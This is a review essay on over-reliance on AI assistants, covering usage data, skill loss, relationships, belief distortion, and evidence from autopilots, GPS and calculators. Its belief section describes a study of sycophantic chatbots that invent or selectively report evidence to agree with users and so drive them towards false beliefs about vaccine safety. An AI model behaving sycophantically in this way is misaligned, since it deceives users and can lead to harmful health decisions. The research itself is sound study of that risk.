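# Over-reliance on AI assistants: evidence on judgement, relationships and the perception of the world

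## What over-reliance means and what people use AI for

An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that people use for tasks, information or advice. Over-reliance means relying on such a system when another available option would leave a person with better results, abilities or relationships. Critics of heavy use claim that it weakens people's judgement and skill, makes their relationships weaker, and distorts their picture of the world. Any of these effects could occur without the others. Someone could become a worse writer without becoming lonelier, or hold more accurate beliefs than before but lose the ability to check them.

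Few technical AI papers address these worries. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) ran a keyword search over about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to users' thinking or mental health.

### Who uses assistants, and for what

OpenAI says its chatbot ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*).

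Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 U.S. adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half used chatbots. Pew's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* reports that 8% of adults use them about once a day, 12% several times a day and 4% almost constantly. Daily use falls from 34% among people aged 30 to 49 to 7% among those 65 and over, according to Pew's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily*.

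About four in ten adults in the same survey used a chatbot to search for information, and 38% of those with jobs used one for work. Thirteen percent got news from one. One in ten, or roughly a fifth of chatbot users, used one for emotional support, and a smaller share used one for companionship. Six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. That is more people than use chatbots, so AI-written text also reaches people who don't use chatbots.

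OpenAI's records give a different view because they count messages, not people. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to sort a representative sample of conversations by topic. Three topics made up nearly 80% of the total. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite that study's shares for 1.1 million conversations: 28.8% practical guidance, 24.4% seeking information, 23.9% writing, and 1.9% relationships or personal reflection. Use outside work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total.

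*What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary of the same study, gives slightly different figures of 28.1% for writing and 21.3% for information-seeking. These are probably averages over a longer period, since the mix was changing. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, from the United Nations University, reports that writing fell from 36% to 24% of use while information-seeking rose from 14% to 24%. It also puts tutoring at roughly a tenth of all messages, which is relevant to any argument about learning.

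The 1.9% is compatible with Pew's one in ten because it is a share of messages, while Pew's figure is a share of people. A man who writes to ChatGPT about his divorce twice a year and about spreadsheets every day belongs to Pew's tenth but adds very little to the 1.9%. Of 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is more than 47 million. On the blog forklightning, one of the study's co-authors uses the message data to dispute a *Harvard Business Review* article that named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. That article drew on posts in forums such as Reddit and Quora, where people presumably write about the uses they find remarkable.

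Newer data show a broadly similar pattern. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, guidance, writing and information-seeking are still the most common uses, while making or analysing images and other media has reached 7.8% of messages. People are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or perform a task at work as outside it. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the series to September 2026. It covers only accounts that individuals manage and excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it probably understates business and technical use.

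Those omissions matter more now that assistants also act. An agent is an AI system that carries out the steps of a task itself, for instance by operating a browser. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), which announced an early one, includes the example of planning a Japanese breakfast for four and buying the ingredients. Its successor, Dots, came out in September 2026. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, making travel arrangements, budgeting, debugging computer systems and writing code among the jobs it is meant to do. According to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026), each Dot has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working after the user has closed the chat, but asks for approval before sensitive actions. These accounts describe what the product can do,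 not how many people use it that way. They do suggest that someone who delegates a booking may see only a request for approval and a receipt, whereas someone who asks for advice has to read the answer before acting on it.

### What the terms mean

*Cognitive offloading* is using something outside the head, such as a shopping list or a calculator, to reduce the mental work a task demands. Offloading need not be a loss, and philosophers who defend the "extended mind" even count a dependable tool as part of a person's own thinking.

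Chalkidis and Søgaard define over-reliance as excessive dependence, and distinguish it from overconfidence, which is excessive trust. Whether offloading is excessive depends on the person's alternatives. A villager with no doctor within a day's travel may be sensible to rely heavily on an assistant's medical advice. The same behaviour could be over-reliance for someone who lives across the street from a free clinic.

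Arguments about skill go wrong most often by mixing up what a person produces with an AI and what the person can do without it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, gives these quantities separate symbols. Y is the immediate output, such as an essay that a student writes with ChatGPT's help. K₀ is what the student could do alone beforehand, and K₁ is what the student can do alone after a period of use. The change in ability is

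ΔK = K₁ − K₀

and it counts as learning if it lasts over time and carries over to unfamiliar problems. Y can go up while ΔK is zero or negative. It can also go up along with ΔK, as it would with a good tutor.

*Unaided performance* is how well a person does a task once the AI is gone. A poor score ten minutes after losing the assistant might reflect missing knowledge or only the disruption of losing a tool, and a second test some weeks later helps to tell these apart. People's own impressions are little help here. Three in ten of the adults whom Gottfried and colleagues surveyed thought chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% thought chatbots hurt it, but productivity concerns what people produce with the AI available, and few have reason to test how well they work without it.

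*Deskilling* is losing a skill through lack of practice. An experienced translator who has spent three years approving machine drafts may have deskilled. A trainee who started with machine drafts and never learned to translate has a different problem, because there was no skill to lose. Researchers can show deskilling only if they have an earlier measure of the same person's ability, whereas to show a failure to learn they need to compare the person with similar learners who didn't use the AI. Fan adds that someone can be an expert and a novice at once, as when an expert programmer picks up an unfamiliar code library.

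*Persistence*, a related quantity, is the willingness to keep working at a hard problem. Researchers often measure it by how rarely a person skips problems. It could fall even if the person's knowledge doesn't, because someone who can solve a problem may still give up on it early.

*Emotional dependence* means needing an AI for comfort or company so much that being without it causes distress. Frequent use alone doesn't establish this. An accountant may have an assistant open for eight hours a day and not think of it on Sunday, while someone who talks to one for fifteen minutes each night may be distraught when the service goes down. Rising use doesn't establish dependence either. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Growing dependence would produce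 that pattern, but so would people discovering what the product is good for.

*Displacement* happens when AI use takes the place of something else, such as practice or contact with other people. It can happen even if the user doesn't treat the assistant as a friend. A junior employee who asks ChatGPT how to format a report has one fewer reason to talk to a colleague, so even practical questions could affect loneliness.

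*Automation bias* is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it to be wrong. *Sycophancy* is an AI's tendency to agree with or affirm the user whether or not this is warranted. The two can reinforce each other when an assistant agrees with a user's mistaken idea and the user takes the agreement as independent confirmation.

### When accepting the answer is sensible

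Suppose a person answers 70% of a set of 1,000 questions correctly, and an assistant answers 90% correctly. The person would get 700 right alone and 900 right by accepting every answer the assistant gives.

If the person checks each answer, they catch and correct half of the assistant's 100 errors, but they also wrongly overturn 5% of its 900 correct answers. They gain 50 correct answers and lose 45, which brings the total to 905, or 90.5%. A thousand checks add only five correct answers, so most people with other things to do would reasonably skip them.

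The general rule is short. Let *a* be the assistant's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the person catches and corrects, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the person spoils. Accuracy with checking is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

and this beats plain acceptance when c/f is greater than a/(1 − a). In the example c/f is 10 and a/(1 − a) is 9, so checking only just pays. If the assistant were right 70% of the time, the same checker would lift the result to 81.5%. With an assistant at 95%, the same checker would drag it down to 92.75%. The better the assistant, the more skill a person needs before checking does any good.

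A person who stops checking also stops practising. Suppose their catch rate falls from 50% to 40% through lack of practice. Checking then gives 89.5% accuracy, and accepting everything becomes the more accurate policy. Each decision was defensible, yet the person ends up less able to notice when the assistant fails, and perhaps no longer able to get 70% alone. The arithmetic shows only that sensible choices today would not prevent such a decline, and evidence is needed to establish whether skills do decay like this.

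The example is also too simple, and it understates how useful checking can be. It treats all errors as equally serious, when catching one wrong drug dose could justify a great many wasted checks. It also has the person check every answer. If they could instead pick out 200 doubtful answers that contain 80 of the 100 errors, checking only those would correct 40 errors and spoil 6 correct answers. That would leave 934 correct answers, for a fifth of the effort. But knowing which answers to doubt takes some command of the subject, which heavy users may be losing.

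### How to read the experiments

Some surveys find that heavier users of AI score lower on critical thinking, but this correlation does not establish the cause. AI use might weaken thinking, people who dislike hard thinking might use more AI, or something else, such as age, might drive both. Zhao and colleagues addressed this problem by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the outset, so the longer abstention explains any later gap too large to be luck. Researchers call this design, in which existing users stop using a technology for a time, a *deactivation experiment*. Random assignment does not explain the effects of choices that participants make for themselves. In several trials that Fan reviews, participants who asked an assistant for explanations or hints did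 better afterwards than those who asked for finished work, but they had chosen how to use it, and keener learners may be more likely to ask for explanations.

An *effect size*, often written *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores. If scores typically spread 15 points around the average, a *d* of 0.4 is six points. Psychologists commonly call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Fan cites an experiment in which software engineers who learned a new library with AI help did worse on a later quiz than engineers who learned it without AI, by a *d* of 0.738. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 77% of the AI group scored below the other group's average, compared with the 50% expected if AI had no effect. Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without AI lowered loneliness by a *d* of 0.10. On the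 same bell curve assumption, about 54% of the people who gave up AI were less lonely than the other group's average. A difference that small would be hard to notice in one person, but across a billion users it could add up to a lot of people. They also report a p-value of 0.03, which means that if giving up AI had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

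## Theories of how reliance could change people

### Skill

When people can hand a mental task to a tool, they weigh the effort it would save against what they expect to lose. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, proposed that this choice depends on metacognition, or people's beliefs about their own thinking. Later experiments fit the proposal. According to *Children Show More Selective Cognitive Offloading After First Being Compelled to Offload*, adults offload more when a task is demanding, and they act on their beliefs about its difficulty and their own competence even when those beliefs are wrong. *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology* reports that people also offload more when a tool responds quickly and takes fewer steps to use.

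An assistant responds in seconds to a single typed sentence, so the theory predicts a great deal of offloading. It also suggests how people could misjudge whether offloading is worthwhile. A student who considers having ChatGPT write a paragraph can see that it would save twenty minutes and can guess the risk of a bad paragraph. The student could overlook the lost practice because it has no consequences until the exam.

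According to the argument that reliance weakens skill, a student who relies on an assistant practises less, so the skill fades or never forms. Fast answers also lead the student to expect problems to be easier, and ten minutes of ordinary struggle starts to feel like a sign that something is wrong. Because the finished work is good, the student mistakes some of the assistant's ability for their own and sees no need to practise. All this makes it more tempting to hand over the next task. In Frankel's *AI may blunt our thinking skills* (2025), the philosopher Andy Clark says that "offloading begets offloading". In the extreme case, which some psychologists call cognitive surrender, a person adopts the AI's answer without weighing it.

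The step about practice has the most support. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a review that Risko co-wrote, concludes that people who offload their practice entirely will almost certainly learn less. Drawing on research on "desirable difficulties", Fan argues that recalling, checking and correcting feel like obstacles but often produce the learning that lasts. However, *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* describes how an assistant could outline a dense article, freeing the reader to compare its claims and test its assumptions, and so to practise more of what matters. A delayed test without AI could decide between these predictions. If people who had offloaded the routine parts did as well as everyone else, the step would not hold for that kind of use.

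The claim about felt difficulty would be hard to defend if people who lost access to an assistant worked on hard problems for as long as people who never had one. It would also be weaker if they gave up sooner at first but recovered within a few minutes.

I find the step about inflated self-assessment harder to fit with the rest.

Risko and Gilbert argue that people offload more when they think they are bad at a task. If so, someone who overrates their own ability because of ChatGPT should offload less, which should slow any spiral of growing reliance. The spiral would continue only if people overrate what they can do with the assistant, or stop wondering what they could do without it. *Children Show More Selective Cognitive Offloading After First Being Compelled to Offload* provides a small piece of evidence against a spiral, since children became more selective about offloading after a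 period in which they had to do it indiscriminately.

Even if all the steps hold, the damage might not spread far beyond the skills people stop practising. Cash and colleagues separate skills, such as arithmetic, from basic abilities, such as working memory and selective attention. Training programmes aimed at basic abilities mostly improve only performance on the trained task. If practice does so little to raise these abilities, losing some practice may do little to lower them. However, schooling does appear to raise them modestly, and nobody yet knows how decades of offloading, or offloading from early childhood, would affect them.

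### A mathematical model of decline and growth

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, put the broader fear into equations. X is fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Y is crystallised intelligence, which consists of accumulated knowledge and skills. Both use the IQ scale, where 100 is average and 15 points is one standard deviation. With time in years and no AI, the calibrated equations are

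dX/dt = 8.37 − 0.244X + 0.125Y

dY/dt = 2.13 − 0.155Y + 0.161X

The left side of each equation is the rate at which one ability changes. Each ability has a constant input and a loss proportional to its own level, and each supports the other. Gains and losses balance at the baseline, X = 87.7 and Y = 104.5. The numbers are meant to give a plausible picture of ageing from 20 to 60 and were not fitted to a population.

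Z is the capability of AI. It follows

ε dZ/dt = Z(1 − Z/Zmax), with Zmax = M + 0.220X + 0.312Y

where M is the part of AI capability that does not depend on human ability. Because ε is tiny, Z reaches its ceiling almost at once by the standards of human ageing. The model then compares Z with a human composite, C = 100 + (X + Y − 200)/1.817, and turns the ratio R = Z/C into a strength of influence:

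h = R⁴/(R⁴ + 1)

AI changes each of the four coefficients on X and Y by ωh, where ω sets the direction and maximum size of the effect and can differ for each coefficient. With M at zero, R is about 0.54 and h is about 0.08, so AI has about 8% of its maximum effect. At R = 1, where AI matches the human composite, h is 0.5. The 0.54 is based on benchmark scores that predate the best models of late 2026, so R is probably higher now.

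Suppose that AI wears down reasoning but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. The equations become

dX/dt = 8.37 − 0.244(1 + nh)X + 0.125Y

dY/dt = 2.13 − 0.155Y + 0.161(1 + ph)X

Let n be 0.5, which means that AI at full strength would increase the loss of fluid intelligence by half. Jolakoski and colleagues report the following long-run changes from the baseline:

| Help with building knowledge (p) | Change in X | Change in Y |
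|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −5.80 | −4.08 |
| 0.70 | −2.10 | +3.36 |
| 1.20 | +2.27 | +12.18 |

With the printed coefficients, the changes are about a tenth smaller but go in the same directions. Knowledge ends above its baseline when p exceeds n. Reasoning recovers only when p exceeds 1.89n, which is 0.945 here, because it benefits only through the extra knowledge.

In the same model, a gradual rise in M can remove the stable balance and cause a collapse if AI at full strength would more than cancel what reasoning contributes to knowledge. With other settings, fluid intelligence swings between 8.6 and 42.6 every 31.5 years, which is implausible for a real person.

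In the model, one ability can decline without reducing the other, and the size of the effects can determine whether the overall outcome is a gain or a loss. The model can't predict which outcome to expect, because its authors vary n and p freely and know of no multi-year record from which to estimate them. It also has no variable for how much someone uses AI, so a heavy user and an abstainer differ only if they are assigned different values of ω. Cash and colleagues give reason to doubt its premise that AI can change fluid intelligence by several points. If heavy users followed for several years did as well as similar light users on unfamiliar reasoning problems, the loss of reasoning that the model includes would be small or absent.

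### Relationships

One hypothesis is that people who finish chores faster with an AI assistant spend some of the time saved with friends or family. The displacement hypothesis is that people ask an assistant questions they would otherwise have asked colleagues and neighbours, and so miss short conversations and whatever might have followed from them. Armitage and Redshaw (2024), in *Can you help me?*, describe other people as one of our oldest thinking tools, a source of reminders, ideas and expertise. If so, an assistant can take the place of other people as well as of tools such as notebooks.

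An assistant can give someone more time with friends while reducing their contact with colleagues. Suppose it saves a woman three hours a week and she spends a tenth of her free time with friends. She gains 18 minutes with them. If she also stops asking colleagues ten three-minute questions a week, she loses 30 minutes of company. The 18 minutes may be worth more to her, since she spends them with people she likes. But she may also lose chances to make new friends, because a question to a stranger at work can start a friendship and an evening with old friends usually doesn't.

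If the displacement theory is right, people should have more contact with others when the assistant is taken away, whereas if the time-freeing theory is right, they should have less. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell slightly after two weeks without AI. This favours displacement, although a trial like theirs measures only the net effect.

Relying on an assistant could also raise what people expect of their friends. An assistant is available at any hour and, as Time (2026) observes, the user gives nothing in return except data. A user who gets affirmation this easily may come to see it as normal, and think less of a friend who is tired or who thinks the user was wrong. Jolakoski and colleagues suggest that repeated validation could also leave people with less practice at tolerating disagreement, but note that no long-term study has established this. Assistants might also lower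 what people expect of friends, because someone who gets reassurance from ChatGPT may need less of it from a friend. Researchers could test this by randomly giving people either an affirming or a neutral assistant for some months. If people with the affirming one judged their friends no more harshly, the argument that assistants raise expectations would be much weaker.

AI could affect relationships even between people who hardly use it. Frankel describes an argument by Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo that a careful apology helps to repair a friendship partly because the effort it takes is a sign of sincerity. Once anyone can produce such an apology in seconds with AI, the recipient has less reason to believe it, even if the sender spent an hour writing it. The argument would be wrong if recipients forgave just as readily when they suspected AI help.

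### Belief

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a model of how a user could come to mistake a chatbot's agreement for fresh evidence. Their imaginary user follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and makes no mistakes in applying it. Suppose she is unsure whether vaccines are dangerous, and that they are in fact safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

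1. The user states an opinion in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two news items. Each is reassuring with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe, and 2/5 if they are dangerous.
3. The chatbot reports one item. With probability π, it gives whatever report best supports the opinion she just stated, and invents one if necessary. Otherwise it picks an item at random and reports it truthfully.
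4. The user revises her belief.

A naive user assumes that π is zero. An alarming report multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5, and a reassuring report divides them by 1.5. If she starts at 50%, three alarming reports in a row raise her estimate to 60%, then 69%, then 77%. She passes 99% when she has heard twelve more alarming reports than reassuring ones. The authors call this a catastrophic spiral because someone so sure might act on the belief and cancel a vaccination.

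With an honest chatbot, 60% of reports are reassuring and she tends to move towards the truth. The chance that alarming reports ever outnumber reassuring ones by twelve is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. If half the replies are sycophantic, 45% of reports are alarming at the start, because a sycophantic reply is alarming half the time and an honest one 40% of the time. After two alarming reports she is 69% sure of the danger and usually says so, which raises the chance that the next report is alarming to about 55%. From then on, her expected movement is away from the truth. She treats the replies as new evidence, although many of them reflect what she told the chatbot.

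Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven rates of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an honest chatbot even when a tenth of replies were sycophantic, and when every reply was sycophantic, half of the conversations ended in one. A chatbot that invented reports at random also misled some users, but fewer, because its errors were unrelated to the users' opinions.

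In the simulations, sycophantic chatbots that reported only true items caused fewer spirals than those that lied, but still more than honest chatbots. A chatbot limited to true items can still choose which ones to report. If it can choose between two, at least one will be alarming 64% of the time. When every reply is sycophantic and the user is 77% convinced of the danger, 53% of the true reports she receives will be alarming.

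In a further test, the user correctly understood the chatbot's methods and estimated how often its replies were sycophantic (π) as she went along. She did much better. When most replies were sycophantic, she noticed the pattern and discounted them. But at values of π from 0.1 to 0.5, spirals were still more common than with an honest chatbot, because she could not be sure whether an alarming report after an alarmed message was flattery or simply the day's news. A chatbot that flattered her with selected truths misled her more than one that lied, probably because selection is harder to detect.

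However, because this user has an accurate picture of her source, she should be wrong about once in every hundred times she is 99% sure. Her rate of catastrophic spirals therefore can't exceed about 1%, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thinks possible. The much larger rates apply to a user who mistakes a flatterer for a neutral source. Even a rate below 1% could matter across a billion users.

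The paper treats its ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well humans could resist. That limit applies only to people who get all their evidence from the chatbot. Someone who also calls a doctor has a source that the model leaves out, and may do better than the ideal reasoner despite being worse at probability. If an experiment assigned people to more or less sycophantic assistants and found no difference in their confidence in false claims, that could count against the theory. Researchers who study chat logs count distorted beliefs of this kind as a form of "situational disempowerment".

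### Whether moving a skill outside the head is a loss

The skill argument depends on the assumption that what matters is what people can do alone, which Clark and Chalmers (1998) give a reason to reject in *The Extended Mind*. In their example, retold in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, two people want to visit the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has a failing memory, so he looks up the address in the notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what brain cells do for Inga, and should count as part of his mind. Their parity principle, quoted in *Extended active inference*, is that we should call a process outside the head cognitive if we would call it cognitive "were it done in the head".

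On this view, testing someone without their assistant is like taking away Otto's notebook and concluding that he doesn't know where the museum is. The skill now depends on both the person and the tool, so it makes sense to measure how well they perform together. This argument requires only that an outside device can be part of how a person processes information, as a calculator might be for someone who always carries one. It can do without the claim about Otto's beliefs, which the philosopher Gertler calls the more contentious half of the argument. The tool doesn't have to work like a brain either. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a later version of the theory in which tools extend thinking by doing what brains do badly. The history of writing is also somewhat encouraging, since Socrates worried that writing would make people forgetful, and few people would now give it up to improve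 their memories.

Clark applied the theory to generative AI in 2025. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argued that AI systems can in principle be parts of an extended mind, but that people need "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits for deciding which outside processes to let in. He told Frankel that people write more original and better-structured essays if they think about a subject before consulting an AI.

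Critics reply that a tool can influence thinking without being part of it. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that even if the critics are right, anyone who disrupts a system that people are using to reason owes them a justification in proportion to what they lose. That seems right as an argument about taking assistants away, but it leaves open whether someone should have come to depend on one.

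The theory's own conditions raise a more damaging objection. Clark and Chalmers require an outside resource to be reliably available, easy to reach and automatically trusted. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that automatic trust is the main way human-AI teams go wrong. A person who uses an assistant well consults it without automatically trusting it, so the assistant does not count as part of their mind under the theory. Clark himself advised Frankel to treat AI like a colleague who sometimes has great ideas and is sometimes badly wrong, whereas Otto trusts his notebook automatically.

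The possibility of losing the tool is only a modest problem for the theory. Suppose a person gets 90% of questions right with an assistant, and that reliance has cut their score without it from 70% to 50%. If the assistant is available 99% of the time, the lost skill lowers their average score by 0.2 percentage points. Brains fail too, and we don't take that as a reason to stop keeping memories in them. But the calculation assumes that outages are unrelated to how much people need the tool. Clark worries about power cuts and cyberattacks, which would take the tool from many people at once, perhaps when they most needed to think clearly.

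A tool that gives wrong answers is a harder case, because the person may also have come to rely on it for the skill needed to notice the error. *Hallucinating with AI* uses the theory to argue that if a person and a chatbot can think together, they can also be deluded together. In that case the pair as a whole is reasoning badly, and counting the assistant as part of the mind does not fix that.

The biggest problem is that a company controls the assistant, whereas Otto writes his own notebook. In *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, researchers secretly added items to lists that volunteers had saved. The volunteers rarely noticed, and often came to remember the added items as real. An assistant gives the company that owns it more scope for manipulation than a word list does, because it can adapt what it writes to each user. If the extended mind thesis is right,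 this worry is more serious, because a company that quietly changed how an assistant answers would be changing part of its users' minds.

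## What earlier automation did to human skills

AI assistants came into wide use only about four years ago. Autopilots, calculators and satellite navigation are much older, and researchers have tested how some users perform without them.

### Operators and pilots

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how engineers automate the tasks in an industrial plant that they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails. The job is hardest during a failure, and an operator who has spent months watching has had little practice running the plant by hand.

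When an experienced operator moves a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output settles quickly, whereas a novice's adjustments make the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that a veteran who has not used the controls for a long time may perform like a novice, and may be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsiness. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. She also passed on a worry that the first automated plants depended on workers who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never learn how.

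Even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most operator training, because faults would be too rare to give operators much practice.

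Her paper is an argument built on earlier research, and it doesn't show that automation makes plants more dangerous overall. Suppose a plant run by hand has ten emergencies a year and its operators mishandle 5% of them, or one every two years. After automation, it has one emergency a year, and the operators, now out of practice, mishandle 30%. They are six times as likely to mishandle any given emergency, but because emergencies are rarer, they mishandle only about one every three years. Regular drills might make the automated plant safer still.

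Airline pilots offer a way to test the argument, and a 1971 experiment suggested which skills they might lose. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. Unlike the pilots in the experiment, airline pilots keep flying and are supposed to check what the automation does.

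In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots had flown for an average of 17,844 hours. For about 27% of that time, very roughly 5,000 hours, they had navigated without a flight management computer, which does most of that work.

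The pilots' handling of the aircraft mostly held up. On the arrival, they strayed from an assigned speed 8% of the time with the autopilot on and 15% of the time without either the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. The difference was not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 pilots ever practised flying with both turned off.

Navigating without the computer went much worse. None of the pilots practised this, and only one got through the arrival, the approach and the aborted landing without a significant error. Fifteen could tune the old radio equipment, so they had not forgotten how it worked. The pilots mostly went wrong by failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude.

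Casner and colleagues also disabled the cockpit's fault warnings and introduced three instrument failures. Nearly all the pilots remarked that something was wrong, but they varied in what they did next:

| Fault | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Strayed from course or altitude, or neared a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 69% | 81% | 75% |
| Skewed heading indicator | 63% | 56% | 38% |
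| False airspeed readings | 94% | 94% | 94% |

All five pilots who didn't check a second altimeter strayed from their altitude, as did seven of the eleven who checked one. With the false airspeed readings, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

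These results fit Bainbridge's argument, but they don't prove that the pilots got worse. The researchers had no earlier scores for them and no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation. They found that pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), and they suggest that following along with the computer maintains the skill. That may be right, but easily distracted people would also make more errors during the test, however well they had kept up their skills.

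### Satellite navigation and search engines

People who follow GPS directions learn less about the route. *Smartphones and Cognition* describes a driving-simulator experiment in which half the drivers studied a map for as long as they liked, while the rest had 20 seconds with it before following spoken directions. The drivers with directions learned less, though they had also had less time with the map. Learning less about one route matters little to someone who will have GPS next time, but it would matter more if years of following directions made people worse at finding their way in general.

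In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) studied 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35. The drivers estimated how many hours they had used GPS in their lives, then searched for objects in virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks. Those with more GPS hours noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps of one maze afterwards. The correlations were weak, at −0.26 and −0.22, so GPS use accounted for about 5 to 7% of the variation between people. GPS hours had no clear relationship with six of the eleven measures, including how quickly people learned either maze.

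About three years later, the researchers retested 13 of the drivers. They had not planned this follow-up, and many of the others had moved away or could not be reached. Among the 13, those who had used GPS more in the meantime declined more at drawing maps (correlation −0.52, 95% confidence interval −0.79 to −0.21). They also declined more on the second of two test trials in the other maze (−0.68), but not on the first (0.05). With so few people, one or two unusual drivers could produce a result like this, and Dahmani and Bohbot warn against strong conclusions.

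The researchers nevertheless think GPS probably caused the decline, because people who used it more did not rate their own sense of direction as worse. If people used GPS more because they were poor navigators, one would expect them to rate themselves as poor. But these self-ratings were a bad guide to ability. They had no relationship with performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse on the second test trial. In the follow-up, the confidence interval for the correlation between GPS use and change in self-rating ran from −0.92 to 0.98, so it could not rule out even a very strong relationship.

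According to *How is GPS used?*, people who depend more on GPS tend to be more anxious about finding their way and less able to learn the layout of new places. This could be because they get less practice, or because people who get lost easily have more use for GPS. An experiment in which drivers gave up GPS for some months could help separate the two explanations.

The "Google effect" is a similar claim about memory. *From digital escape to memory impairment* reports that Sparrow and colleagues (2011) found people less likely to recall information they believe they can look up again. In their best-known experiment, volunteers typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who thought it would erase the statements later remembered more than those who thought it would save them. In another, people who had just faced hard questions were slower to name the colour of words such as "Google",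 as if the questions had made them think of searching.

Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment behind the second result with more people in 2018, as part of a project to check prominent findings in social science, and found no such effect. The result about saving has held up better, though Schooler and Storm reported in 2021 that people remembered saved information less well only if they had reason to think the saving was reliable. That looks more like a sensible use of effort than damage to memory. The volunteers forgot particular facts that they expected to find again, and nobody tested whether their memory had become worse in general.

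### Calculators in school

Calculators have a longer and more reassuring record. Hembree and Dessart combined 79 studies in 1986. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) reports that students who had used calculators in lessons did slightly better than other students on tests taken without calculators (*d* = 0.14). Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies found practically no effect on unaided computation (−0.02).

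Hembree and Dessart found one clear exception in Grade 4, when American children are nine or ten. Pupils who had used calculators did worse without them than pupils who had not used them, by a *d* of 0.15. That figure is based on only seven results, but many children are still mastering arithmetic at that age. An international comparison from 2007 shows a similar pattern. Children of about the same age did worse in countries that let them use calculators freely than in countries that restricted or banned them, while 13- and 14-year-olds did better with free use than under a ban. Countries differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence by itself. *The Calculator Question* (Cavanagh, 2008) reports a Vanderbilt University study in which calculators either helped elementary pupils or made no difference, depending on whether the pupils already knew basic multiplication facts.

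A tool's effect on skills also depends on teaching. In an English project, children had calculators throughout primary school, but their teachers also taught them mental methods and expected them to decide when a calculator was worth using. They became better at arithmetic than children in other schools and used calculators less often. The extra teaching probably explains much of the difference, since the other schools favoured written methods and quick-fire mental sums.

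Hodgen and colleagues caution that most of the studies in Ellington's analysis tested students immediately after the lessons, and that too few retested them later to draw conclusions about retention. The research shows that calculators needn't stop children learning arithmetic, but not how well adults can still do long division after thirty years of using one.

### Technology and ageing

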